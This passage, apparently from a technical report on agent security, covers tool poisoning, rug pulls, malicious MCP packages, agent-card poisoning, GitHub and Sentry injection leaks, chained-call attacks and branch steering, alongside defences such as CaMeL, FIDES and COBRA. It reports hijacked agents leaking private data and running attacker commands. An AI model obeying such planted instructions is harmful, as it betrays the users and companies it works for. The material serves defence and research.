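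Permission to edit one agent can also give an attacker control of others. In July 2026 the security firm Varonis (2026) reported a flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots. An attacker needed only permission to edit one agent's "playbook", which sets out how it handles conversations. Playbooks can contain short pieces of Python code, and the platform ran the code for all of a project's agents in one shared environment. The code had excessive privileges and could overwrite important files, according to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026). An attacker who compromised one agent could therefore take over all the others in the project, record their conversations and steal credentials.

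The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this attack did not involve the model. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026. Separate identities would have helped little because the agents ran their code in the same environment. A company that gives its mail, records and payments agents separate tokens should also run them in separate environments, or code in the mail agent may be able to take the payments agent's token.

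### When a properly authenticated agent obeys an attacker

An attack can succeed even when every credential works as intended. *IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes how an agent can merge a user's identities on several systems into what amounts to one. The researchers, from the security firm Lasso, exploited this in agents that use MCP and in AI browsers. In one example, recounted in SC Media's *Researchers uncover AI identity merge vulnerability*, an agent reads a support ticket with hidden instructions and then exposes information from the user's Gmail and GitHub accounts. Gmail and GitHub can each check that the token they receive is valid, but neither can detect that the request came from the ticket.

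The $1,800 token has the same weakness. In the bank-details fraud, an orchestrator that accepts the email as genuine requests a token to pay $1,800 into the attacker's account within ten minutes. Dana did ask for the filters, and the payments agent's identity is genuine. The token's audience, scope and expiry are also correct, so the accounting system pays the attacker. The narrow token limits the loss to $1,800 instead of $5,000 but does not prevent the fraud.

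It would be safer for the authorization server to take the account number from the company's supplier records instead of from the orchestrator. That works only if the email cannot also cause the records agent to change the number first. Dana could confirm changes to bank details herself, but she would need to check with the supplier some way other than replying to the email.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is studying how companies should identify agents. In February 2026 it published a concept paper called *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which mostly asks questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. A fixed identity would let the purchasing company follow the payments agent's behaviour over months, whereas a new identity for each purchase would make it easier to connect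 a payment to Dana's request. NIST also asks whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organizations, and how to issue and revoke agents' keys. A response from the company Project Navi shows that the paper covers prompt injection and authorization in separate sections.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST has released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

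## Deciding which discovered tools and agents to admit

A narrow token limits what a tool or an agent can do after a company connects it, but the company also has to decide which ones to connect. In many systems, a language model makes much of that decision using descriptions that the tools' own suppliers wrote.

### How discovery works

Suppose the orchestrator needs a tool or agent to collect the filters. It can search a registry (a catalogue of MCP servers or agents), which returns several candidates with a short description of each. Developers can also enter addresses by hand.

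If a candidate is a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, the client requests its tool list, as in the weather example. Since the protocol's July 2026 revision, the client can first send an optional server/discover request to learn what the server supports. The revision also requires each list to include a freshness time, the period for which the client can reuse its copy. A tool's definition may change while the system is in use, and servers can notify clients when their lists change. The revision forbids lists from varying between connections, which makes them easier to compare, but a hostile server can ignore that rule.

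If the candidate is an A2A agent, the client fetches its agent card, usually from a standard address on the agent's web domain. Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* points out that the standard address also makes a company's own agents trivial for attackers to find.

The client then puts the names and descriptions into the context along with the user's request, and the model picks a candidate. Nobody has yet checked whether the descriptions are true. The context also includes the descriptions of the candidates the model rejects.

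### Descriptions that contain instructions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker offers a tool whose description includes instructions for the model. The agent reads these instructions as soon as the client loads the tool list, whereas it reads a hostile email only if its task leads it to the inbox.

Such an instruction can also stay inactive until a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation to the attacker when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could instead be text that looks like a password or an internal project name. The attacker would then receive mostly valuable conversations, and the tool would appear harmless the rest of the time.

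A tool's description can change how the agent uses another supplier's tools. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a server of their own that offered a "fact of the day". Their tool's description included an instruction about the WhatsApp server's sending tool. When the agent next sent a message, it changed the recipient to the attacker's number and added the user's chat history.

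The agent never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool, so running the hostile server in an isolated environment would not have helped. The user did have to approve the WhatsApp message, but the approval window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a message saying "Hi", with the stolen text out of view to the right.

The researchers then tried the attack without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing the instruction. They still obtained the user's contacts, but they had to adapt the text and found the attack somewhat harder. They suggest this may be because models treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions. If so, admitting a server gives its supplier more influence over the agent than a stranger gets by sending a message. Both experiments date from April 2025, and newer models resist many more injections.

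Agent cards have the same weakness. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) shows how a remote agent's card can carry instructions into the context of the agent planning the work. Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All* traces the problem to systems that copy an outside agent's card into the delegating agent's instructions. It demonstrates data theft, phishing, denial of service and spread to other systems, all while the system appears to the user to work normally. At the purchasing company, a hostile courier's card could therefore interfere with a payment even if the orchestrator gave the delivery to a competitor.

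### Lookalikes and changes after approval

The server offered a harmless fact-of-the-day description the first time it ran and switched to the hostile one the second time, so a user who read the description before approving it would have found nothing wrong. Invariant calls this switch a "rug pull". Some clients showed users the original description but did not notify them when it changed. An attacker could also make the hostile version hard to trace by limiting it to a short period or to certain users.

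In September 2025 a real attacker used a similar approach with a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service for companies. The attacker copied a legitimate project of the same name from the code-sharing site GitHub and published the copy on npm, a public library of software packages, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

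Koi Security, which reported the attack, found that the first 16 versions, 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September and reports more than 1,643 downloads of the package before its removal, though download counts don't show how many companies sent email through it. A public warning appeared in the vulnerability database OSV on 26 September, nine days after the release.

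The two attacks would need different checks. Invariant's server changed the description that the model read. The postmark-mcp attacker changed only the code, so an agent that reread the tool's description would have seen no difference.

Public registries do not reliably keep out hostile servers. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the firm's researchers got a trial malicious entry into nine of the 11 MCP registries they tested. The firm advises users to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's official registry.

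### Exaggerated abilities and familiar names

An agent can also attract work by overstating what it can do. *Agent In the Middle*, a post by Neaves (2025) for the security firm Trustwave, describes a test of this in which a host agent chose among four dummy agents. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth, RogueAgent, had a card claiming that it did everything well and should always get the task.

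Neaves asked for the value of one British pound in US dollars. In its reasoning, the model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, but it chose RogueAgent. An attacker who controlled the chosen agent could read the user's data and return a false exchange rate. Neaves reports asking only one model one question, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often. He also assumed that the attacker would start by breaking into an agent the company already used and rewriting its card.

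Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, measured a subtler influence on the choice, the name of the model that a sub-agent appears to run on. They started with 30 scenarios, such as a request to free disk space with a cleaning tool that deletes every cache directory. They made 63 versions of each by combining seven ways of displaying the sub-agents' identities, three harmful goals and three rules on how many sub-agents the orchestrator had to consult. Each of the resulting 1,890 tasks had four sub-agents, one with a harmful goal and three that worked for the user. They ran the tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrator model and agent software, and 27,826 of the 30,240 runs were valid.

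In some tasks, each sub-agent was labeled as coming from the same model family as the orchestrator or a different one. The orchestrator obtained the harmful sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were truthful and 74.6% when they were reversed. The difference in the system's final actions was much smaller, with the harmful response determining the action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Even that difference may not be entirely due to the labels, because the models behind the sub-agents change along with the labels in the paper's worked examples.

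Other sub-agents often failed to correct the mistake. When one of them contradicted the harmful response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let the harmful sub-agent act in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100.0% across the 16 systems. When the orchestrator could decide how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks contained no contradicting evidence. An AI model scored the runs, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

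Judging agents by outcomes can be misleading. Under OpenCode, one of the three agent programs, the two Kimi models left the least harm at the end of a task but had the highest rates of siding with the harmful sub-agent after a contradiction, at 92.0% and 100.0%.

### An admission procedure

The purchasing company can take most of this decision away from the model by setting up a private registry, a list of servers and agents it has approved, and preventing the orchestrator from searching anywhere else. The inventory's entry for "any courier agent" then becomes a short list of named agents. This makes the system less adaptable. If all the approved couriers are on strike, an employee has to book a delivery by hand or ask for a new courier to be added.

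Suppose the company wants to add the agent of a courier called Northway. An employee first confirms who publishes the agent by taking Northway's web domain from an existing contract and checking that the agent's card comes from that domain. The employee can't rely on the domain listed on the card, because an impostor could list its own. For a downloaded MCP server, the employee can start from the supplier's official website. Anyone who had asked Postmark about postmark-mcp would have learned that the company had not published it.

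The company then checks the card's signature. To sign a card, Northway's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It then signs the hash with a private key that only Northway holds. The company can verify the signature with Northway's public key, which it should also get through the contract or Northway's own domain.

A valid signature proves that the holder of Northway's key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true or that the agent will behave well. The attacker behind postmark-mcp could have signed the hostile version just as he could have signed the 16 before it. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) notes that nothing inherently ties an agent card to the program that is running. If an attacker took over Northway's server, the company might find a valid card and still send its request to the attacker.

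A signature can do harm if the orchestrator treats it as a recommendation. Mao and colleagues tested three defences on one model, Minimax-M3, in three agent programs. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine raised the final harm score in all three, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode but only from 16.7 to 16.9 in OpenClaw. The researchers think the proof made the identities more credible. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the final harm score still rose slightly in two of the three programs. Requiring a check before the agent changed anything helped in two programs but made most measurements worse in OpenClaw, where few of the safer responses reached the orchestrator.

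These results come from one model, but they support a precaution. The company can use Northway's signature when deciding whether to admit the agent, then leave "verified" out of the orchestrator's context. It can also replace Northway's description with its own, such as "Quotes and books deliveries within 200 miles". The orchestrator then never reads Northway's card, so hidden instructions and exaggerated claims in the card can't affect its choice.

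Before Northway's agent handles real work, the company tries it on invented orders and addresses. The test orchestrator has no access to the real inbox, records or payments. Staff can see whether the agent quotes sensible prices and whether it asks for anything a courier doesn't need, such as a list of suppliers, but they can't tell from a trial how it will behave later.

The company therefore stores a hash of the card it reviewed. For an MCP server, it stores a hash of each tool definition, including the name, description and input schema. The company's client must recompute the hash every time it fetches a definition, before the text reaches the model, because the operator of a hostile server has no reason to announce a change. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity checks as a separate category of threat. The security vendor PolicyLayer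 also recommends identifying each server by a hash of its software package instead of its name.

If a hash no longer matches, the client stops using the tool or agent and shows a reviewer the old and new versions side by side. Most changes will be harmless, such as a new version number or delivery area, and a reviewer who has approved dozens of them may start to skim. The company can reduce reviews by hashing each field separately and accepting new version numbers automatically.

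The checks cover different attacks, as the table shows. The last column is for the attack Neaves had in mind, in which someone breaks into an approved agent and rewrites its card.

| Check | Invariant's WhatsApp attack | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Approved agent with a rewritten card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Only if the attacker poses as someone else | Catches it | Misses it |
| Signature | Misses it if the attacker signs his own text | Misses it if the attacker signs his own package | Catches it unless the attacker has the signing key |
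| Hash of the definition or card | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Hash of the software package | Misses it, because the same package contains both descriptions | Flags the new version for review | Does not apply to a remote agent |
| Trial | Catches it only if testers restart the server | Catches it only if testers examine outgoing email | Misses it, because the break-in comes later |

Northway's agent runs on Northway's machines, so the purchasing company cannot inspect or hash its code. Northway can change the model, instructions or tools behind the agent without changing the agent's card. The purchasing company should therefore keep treating the agent's replies as untrusted input even after admitting it. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers are still working on questions of server identity and provenance, which its security group shares with the groups responsible for registries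 and server cards.

### The dispute over starting local servers

A company that admits an MCP server to its own machines is agreeing to run someone else's program there. The client starts the local server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges text with it over standard input and output (stdio). Anyone who can change that command can make the machine run something else.

OX Security's researchers were studying GPT Researcher, a tool that lets users add an MCP server by entering a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they found that the host machine ran any command they entered, even when no MCP server started. They traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code, and in 2026 the firm called it a critical design flaw in MCP. The firm says it ran commands on six live services, and its reports led to at least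 ten entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. It also estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, but this figure is much less certain than the demonstrations.

Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design. It told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user must explicitly permit the change to the settings file. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* similarly says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the MCP software does not try to protect the client from it. Stdio is not a sandbox, so it does not restrict what the server can reach, and the policy makes whoever installs the server responsible for isolating it.

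Many other suppliers agreed with Anthropic. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists projects from LangChain, Amazon and NVIDIA among those that rejected its reports. Some said they had designed their products to let users run code. Others said developers who used their software were responsible for securing it, or that a sandbox already contained the danger.

Anthropic's argument about permission makes sense for a programmer who edits the settings on their own laptop. It is much weaker for a public website, where a stranger can supply the command and the owner of the machine never sees it. OX also found that in the programming tool Windsurf, hostile web content could make the agent register a malicious server without any action by the user. The other programming tools OX tested required at least one approval, though users might not understand what they were approving.

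OX's headline is also broader than its finding. Smimite, who used the report to audit his own company's MCP server, argues that the problem it describes is narrower than a casual reader might assume. The commands become dangerous when untrusted input can reach the launch settings. Cantina identifies the same condition but still considers the problem architectural.

OX wants the official MCP libraries to restrict what a client can launch, for example with a list of permitted commands. This change would protect every product that adopted the new version. But such a list is hard to get right. In OX's own tests, researchers got around the command lists in two products, Upsonic and Flowise, because some of the permitted commands can run others. A useful list would have to restrict arguments as well as commands. OX also suggests letting clients start only servers described in a manifest, which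 would probably be safer but would make it harder for developers to run their own servers.

Anthropic is right that any program that starts local servers has to run commands, but leaving the precautions to each developer has worked badly, as OX argues, since so many products contain the same mistake. ITPro quotes OX's researchers as saying that "developers are not security engineers".

The Model Context Protocol guidance requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the user the exact command in full and get explicit approval before running it. However, an employee who cannot understand the command gains little from seeing it, and the guidance recommends a sandbox but does not require one.

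The purchasing company should therefore let only administrators choose launch commands, and keep the settings file where neither agents nor ordinary users can change it. An administrator can install the exact package version the company reviewed and run it in a sandbox with access only to the files and credentials it needs. A local server for stock queries, for example, could not reach the inbox or the bank.

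## Limiting what a chain of tool calls can do

Admission checks and most permissions cover one tool at a time, but an agent can do harm by combining tools that are each safe on their own. Suppose the purchasing company drops its sub-agents and gives all its tools to a single agent. The agent is allowed to read supplier contracts because it needs the agreed prices, and to send email because suppliers expect answers. If it reads the filter contract and then emails the prices to a rival supplier, it has leaked them without exceeding its permissions.

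A person who approves each call would probably do little better. The request to read a contract looks routine. The later request is to email some prices to a known supplier, and the approval screen doesn't show that the prices came from the contract the agent read nine calls earlier. To catch the leak, a check has to follow the data from one call to the next.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

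Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates such a leak with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories (project folders) and a public one for a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and they filed one containing instructions for an agent. They then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the project's open issues. It read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The data included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

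GitHub's server worked as designed, and the agent used only permissions it had. As Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, that one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. By default, Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, asks the user to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule covering pairs of calls, under which an agent that has used one repository may not use another in the same session. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a developer's agent from copying a fix between two of the developer's own projects. In August, GitHub (2025) announced a narrower measure, which scans MCP calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. A scanner can recognize a token by its format, but it can't distinguish a salary from other numbers that way.

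A harmful chain can be as short as two calls. Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use it include a public key so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and anyone can copy that key to send a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how the firm used a false report, disguised as Sentry's own repair advice, to hijack programming agents that read Sentry through MCP. When a developer asked the agent to fix the open errors, it read the report and ran the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. Tenet calls this technique "agentjacking". Either call would be hard to remove, because a programming agent has to read errors and run commands to fix them.

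Tenet saw more than 100 agents act on false reports in controlled tests. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code. A month later, none of Trajectory Labs' 720 injections succeeded against Claude Code, so the rate depends on the attack, the model and the settings. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with usable public keys, but this doesn't show how many let an agent read their error reports.

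Instructions to distrust tool output did not protect the agents. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that an agent treats the false repair as the result of its own investigation, so it never applies the warning about outside data. His explanation is a guess about the model's reasoning, but the failure is a good reason not to rely on such warnings. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter that blocks one specific string. An attacker could presumably get past the filter by rewording the report.

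In both cases a stranger's text started the chain. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studied chains that the user requests. In its example, a user has an agent compress an important document, delete the original as a duplicate and later clear out old ZIP files. Each request is routine, but together they destroy the only copy. The researchers built 483 cases with chains of two to six calls and tested eight models on them. The attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, with up to three attempts at the last step.

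The chains account for only part of that figure. On 390 of the cases, asking for the last step alone worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. The tested agents also had not made the earlier calls themselves but were shown an invented history in which they had. The attacker also knew what data the simulated systems held. On live MCP tools, without that knowledge, the attacks succeeded in 35.5% of 32 tasks, compared with 12.5% without a prepared chain. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

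Li and colleagues also tried telling the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third attempt.

### Restricting the chain before it starts

The simplest structural defence is to limit the agent to a fixed list of the tools its task needs. If Dana asks the agent to compare a quote with the contract price, it can have access to the inbox and the records but not be able to send email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which a model chooses the list before it reads any outside data. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, travel, banking and chat systems. With an agent running GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded when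 it had no defence and 20 succeeded when it used the lists. A list cannot stop an attack that uses only tools the task also needs. For example, an agent that has to answer a supplier's email needs to be able to read and send mail.

A stricter defence fixes the tool calls in advance. The model writes a plan using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and ordinary software then carries it out. This provides control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted input determines which tool calls are possible and in what order. For example, if the plan does not include a payment, instructions in an email cannot add one.

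Some model still has to read untrusted text, such as an email. In the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model reads it but has no tools, while a privileged model makes the plan and never sees it. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a name, such as "quote summary", without seeing the contents. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), two of the best-known defences, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, use this pattern.

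Separating the models protects the plan but not the values that flow through it. If the plan is to send a contract to whatever address a supplier gives in an email, an attacker only has to get their own address into that email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection of these values data-flow security. It requires information-flow control, which means labelling data by source and sensitivity and enforcing rules on where data with each label may go.

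### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines a plan, two models and data labels. Suppose Dana asks the agent to compare the filter supplier's new quote with the contract price and email her a summary.

The privileged model first turns her request into a short program. In plain English, it might read:

1. Get the latest email from the filter supplier and call it "quote".
2. Look up the filter's contract price and call it "price".
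3. Have the quarantined model compare "quote" and "price", and call the result "summary".
4. Email "summary" to Dana.

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. The interpreter is ordinary software with no language model inside, so nothing written in the quote can make it add a fifth line. At the third line, it passes the quote and the price to the quarantined model and stores the text the model returns. If the quote contains the instruction "send all contracts to this address", the quarantined model may repeat the sentence or write a bad summary, but it has no tool for sending anything.

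As it runs, the interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. The summary depends on both the email and the contract record, so it inherits the restrictions on both.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy. The email policy might require every recipient to have permission to read everything the message draws on. Dana is allowed to see contract prices, so the interpreter sends her the summary. If the fourth line named a rival supplier as the recipient, the interpreter would refuse the call, even though the agent has permission to email that supplier.

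### Working out the labels

Costa and colleagues set out the rules for combining labels in their description of FIDES. In the simplest version, each value has two labels. One is for integrity, trusted or untrusted, and the other is for confidentiality, public or confidential. Untrusted is more restrictive than trusted, and confidential is more restrictive than public. A value that depends on several others takes the more restrictive label of each kind. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this operation:

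(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, confidential) = (untrusted, confidential)

In Dana's request, the supplier's email has the first pair of labels and the contract price has the second pair, so her summary gets the third.

| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality | May go to outsiders by email | May set a payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mail | Untrusted | Public | Yes | No |
| Contract with its prices | Trusted | Confidential | No | Yes |
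| Summary of both | Untrusted | Confidential | No | No |

The summary can still go to Dana. It can't be sent outside the company, because it may reveal the contract price, and it can't be used to set a payee, because a stranger may have influenced every word of it. For simplicity, the table treats supplier mail as public, even though the inbox also holds rivals' quotes.

The payee rule blocks the bank-details fraud that the $1,800 token failed to stop, because an account number that arrives by email is untrusted even if the email looks genuine. If the agent copies the number into the supplier records, the number must keep its untrusted label, so either the database must be able to store labels or the policy must block the update.

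The amount needs a different rule because quoted prices also arrive by email. A policy that required every part of a payment to be trusted would stop the company from paying any new quote. FIDES can set a separate rule for each value in a call, so the company could require a trusted payee but accept an untrusted amount up to the $1,800 limit.

Two levels of confidentiality are often too few. For example, the filter supplier already knows its own contract price, so the agent should be able to discuss it with that supplier. FIDES can replace "public" and "confidential" with a list of permitted readers. If Dana, the finance department and the supplier may read the contract, but only Dana and finance may read the budget, then only Dana and finance may read a text based on both. The text's list of possible writers, however, includes everyone on either source's list, because anyone who could have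 altered either source could have influenced the text.

### How FIDES differs from CaMeL

FIDES's planner chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, instead of writing the whole program at the start. When a tool returns data with more restrictive labels than those on the planner's context, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can therefore read a trusted stock figure directly while an email's text stays hidden.

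The planner can also ask the quarantined model about hidden text and limit the form of the answer. For example, it might ask whether the supplier has stopped making the filter and allow only yes or no. An attacker may be able to cause a false answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. A company can accept this limited outside influence and let the planner act on the answer.

FIDES stopped every injection in the AgentDojo tests when its policies were on. Without them, 21 succeeded, about as many as with the fixed tool lists, because nothing prevented the planner from opening the hidden text. The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could come from. A company has to decide what to distrust without seeing the attacks first. FIDES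 also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it depends on the admission checks to keep out poisoned ones.

Adding FIDES and its policies to an agent running GPT-4o cut its completion rate from 98.8% to 52.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 47.6% on those in the chat service Slack. Some of this loss was intentional, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says, and an injection relies on the same behavior. Other failures came from the model confusing the names of stored values, and a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

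Labels also don't track information that leaks through the agent's choice of calls. Suppose the agent sends the supplier a standard "please call us" email only when a quote is above a rival's contract price. The email contains no confidential text, but a supplier who knows the rule learns something about the rival's price. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every outward call after the agent has read something confidential.

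The next table shows how the defences would probably have fared in the GitHub, Sentry and ZIP file cases.

| Defence | GitHub leak | False Sentry report | Deleted ZIP files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each call | Fails if the user has chosen "Always Allow" | Fails if the command looks like a normal repair | Fails, because each call looks harmless |
| Fixed tool list | Works if the list leaves out publishing | Fails, because repairs need commands | Fails unless the list leaves out deletion |
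| Plan made in advance | Works, because reading issues requires no publishing | Works only if the plan specifies the exact commands | Fails, because the user asks for every step |
| Labels and policies | Work | Work, but also block genuine advice from error reports | Fail, because the system trusts the user |

The last column shows that both CaMeL and FIDES depend on the user being honest. Against a dishonest employee or a stolen account, the company has to rely on limits on the user's own authority and on backups that the agent cannot delete.

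### Who writes the policies

CaMeL and FIDES enforce policies, but someone has to set them. Sternberg told TechSpective that no general set of rules could work for every business. For instance, whether an agent should install a software package depends on what the company is building, which the model's developer doesn't know. The purchasing company would have to write a rule for each of its seven tools and revise the rules when it adds an eighth.

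A model can draft the rules. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system in which the privileged model writes limits for each task before it sees outside data. The researchers worked out the correct limits by hand for 30 test cases and compared them with COBRA's. The model got 28 right. One of its two mistakes blocked something the user had authorized, and the other allowed something the user had not authorized. Thirty cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but even one permissive mistake in a hundred would matter for an agent that makes thousands of purchases.

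The right rule can also depend on the situation. The company normally hides the filter supplier's price from rivals, but Dana may want to reveal it to one of them as a bargaining tactic. A fixed list of permitted readers would block her email. Costa and colleagues describe a looser rule that allows confidential data out if only trusted input led to the decision to send it. Dana's own request would meet that condition, but one in a supplier's email would not. The company could instead ask a person to approve each exception, though they warn that frequent prompts wear people down until they approve without reading.

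### Plans that meet surprises

A plan made in advance can go out of date when the agent reads the first email. If the supplier replies that it no longer makes the filter, Dana's four-line program has no step for finding another one. The agent can stop and ask her, or the planner can include a branch for this case from the start. Letting the planner read the email and revise the plan would restore the original danger.

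Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent finds along the way. It did in only 5% of the office tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

The need to plan tool calls in advance matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they can't know whether a window will open or a cookie notice will cover the page. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents as CaMeL-NOVA, using plans meant to cover these events. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of a typical plan consisted of fallbacks that the agent never used.

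Agents also complete fewer tasks when they have to plan without seeing the screen. Zingrillo and colleagues tested the model Sonnet-5 on 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each. It completed 51.0% when it could look at the screen before each step, and 38.8% when it had to plan in advance under COBRA. Merging five draft plans into one with more branches helped. Of 55 tasks that the model had completed under COBRA only on a later attempt, it completed 27 on the first attempt with the merged plans.

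### Branch steering

An attacker can target any branch in an agent's plan by falsifying the information that decides which path the agent takes. Suppose the agent plans to order the filters from the contract supplier at $45 each, or from a backup supplier at up to $60 if the contract supplier has stopped making them. The backup supplier forges an email announcing that the contract supplier has stopped production. The email contains a false statement but no instructions for the agent. The quarantined model reports what the email says, and the interpreter follows the plan exactly, taking the second branch and ordering from the backup supplier.

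Foerster and colleagues named this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

Zingrillo and colleagues then tested such attacks in 74 set-ups. The attacks succeeded 65 times (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 times (90.5%) against an ordinary agent that planned as it went, so fixing the plan in advance made almost no difference to attacks of this kind. But CaMeL-NOVA omits the original CaMeL's data-flow policies, so the result does not show that the complete system would fail as often. Foerster and colleagues left out these policies because it is hard to apply them to mouse clicks. The same click can open a preview or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

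COBRA gets around this by checking the web requests and MCP calls that a click produces. Each branch of the plan has its own permissions for where the agent may send data and what values it may use, and these expire when the agent leaves the branch. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the researchers' own benchmark and wrongly interfered with four of 138 legitimate runs. On four benchmarks by other groups, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

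These results depend on whether COBRA has an approved description of a website's operations. If it does, it can allow a comment but refuse a change to the access keys. Otherwise, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In a test with GitLab and Reddit, all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded without the descriptions, and none did with them.

COBRA also can't detect harm that happens inside a server after a normal call, as happened in 13 of the attacks it missed. It would have missed the hostile version of postmark-mcp for the same reason.

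Limits on each branch reduce the damage from a false statement, but they don't stop the agent from acting on one. In the filter example, the limits would keep the agent from paying an unknown company or spending more than $60 a filter. The backup supplier could still win the order dishonestly, and the company would overpay by up to 40 × $15 = $600. The company could prevent this by requiring a trusted source to confirm the condition, for example through a phone call to the contract supplier.

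COBRA's planner is supposed to ask the user when only untrusted data could settle whether an action is authorized, or when a request lacks an important value, such as a delivery address. It asked in 20 of 22 test cases with missing values. In a separate test of 11 tasks, a simulated user answered the planner's questions. When the user typed in the missing value, COBRA completed ten tasks. When the user told it to take the value from the record on file, it stopped every time, so a real user would have had to look the value up.

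## Checking requests that one agent passes to another

CaMeL and COBRA can follow data through a chain because one program oversees every call. That oversight usually ends when one agent hands work to another. The receiving agent gets a message and perhaps proof of who sent it, but everything that led the sender to write the message stays in the sender's context.

### Who sent a request, and what caused it

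Suppose the purchasing company has gone back to using an orchestrator with three sub-agents and admitted Northway's agent as a courier. Dana asks for a quote to collect the filters on Friday. An attacker has taken over Northway's agent, which replies that it needs a $400 deposit before it can quote, and gives an account number. The orchestrator accepts this claim and tells the payments agent to pay. The payments agent confirms that the message came from the orchestrator and schedules the payment.

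The payments agent checked who sent the request but not what caused the orchestrator to send it. In ordinary software the second question rarely comes up, because a programmer decided in advance when the program requests a payment, but an agent may request one because of a sentence it has just read. Better authentication would not have helped, because the message did come from the orchestrator.

The orchestrator is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, but it does the damage using another agent's authority instead of its own. Its message is also a case of boundary laundering, in which untrusted data from one agent reaches the next as if it were a trusted instruction.

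### The agents in Google's adk-python repository

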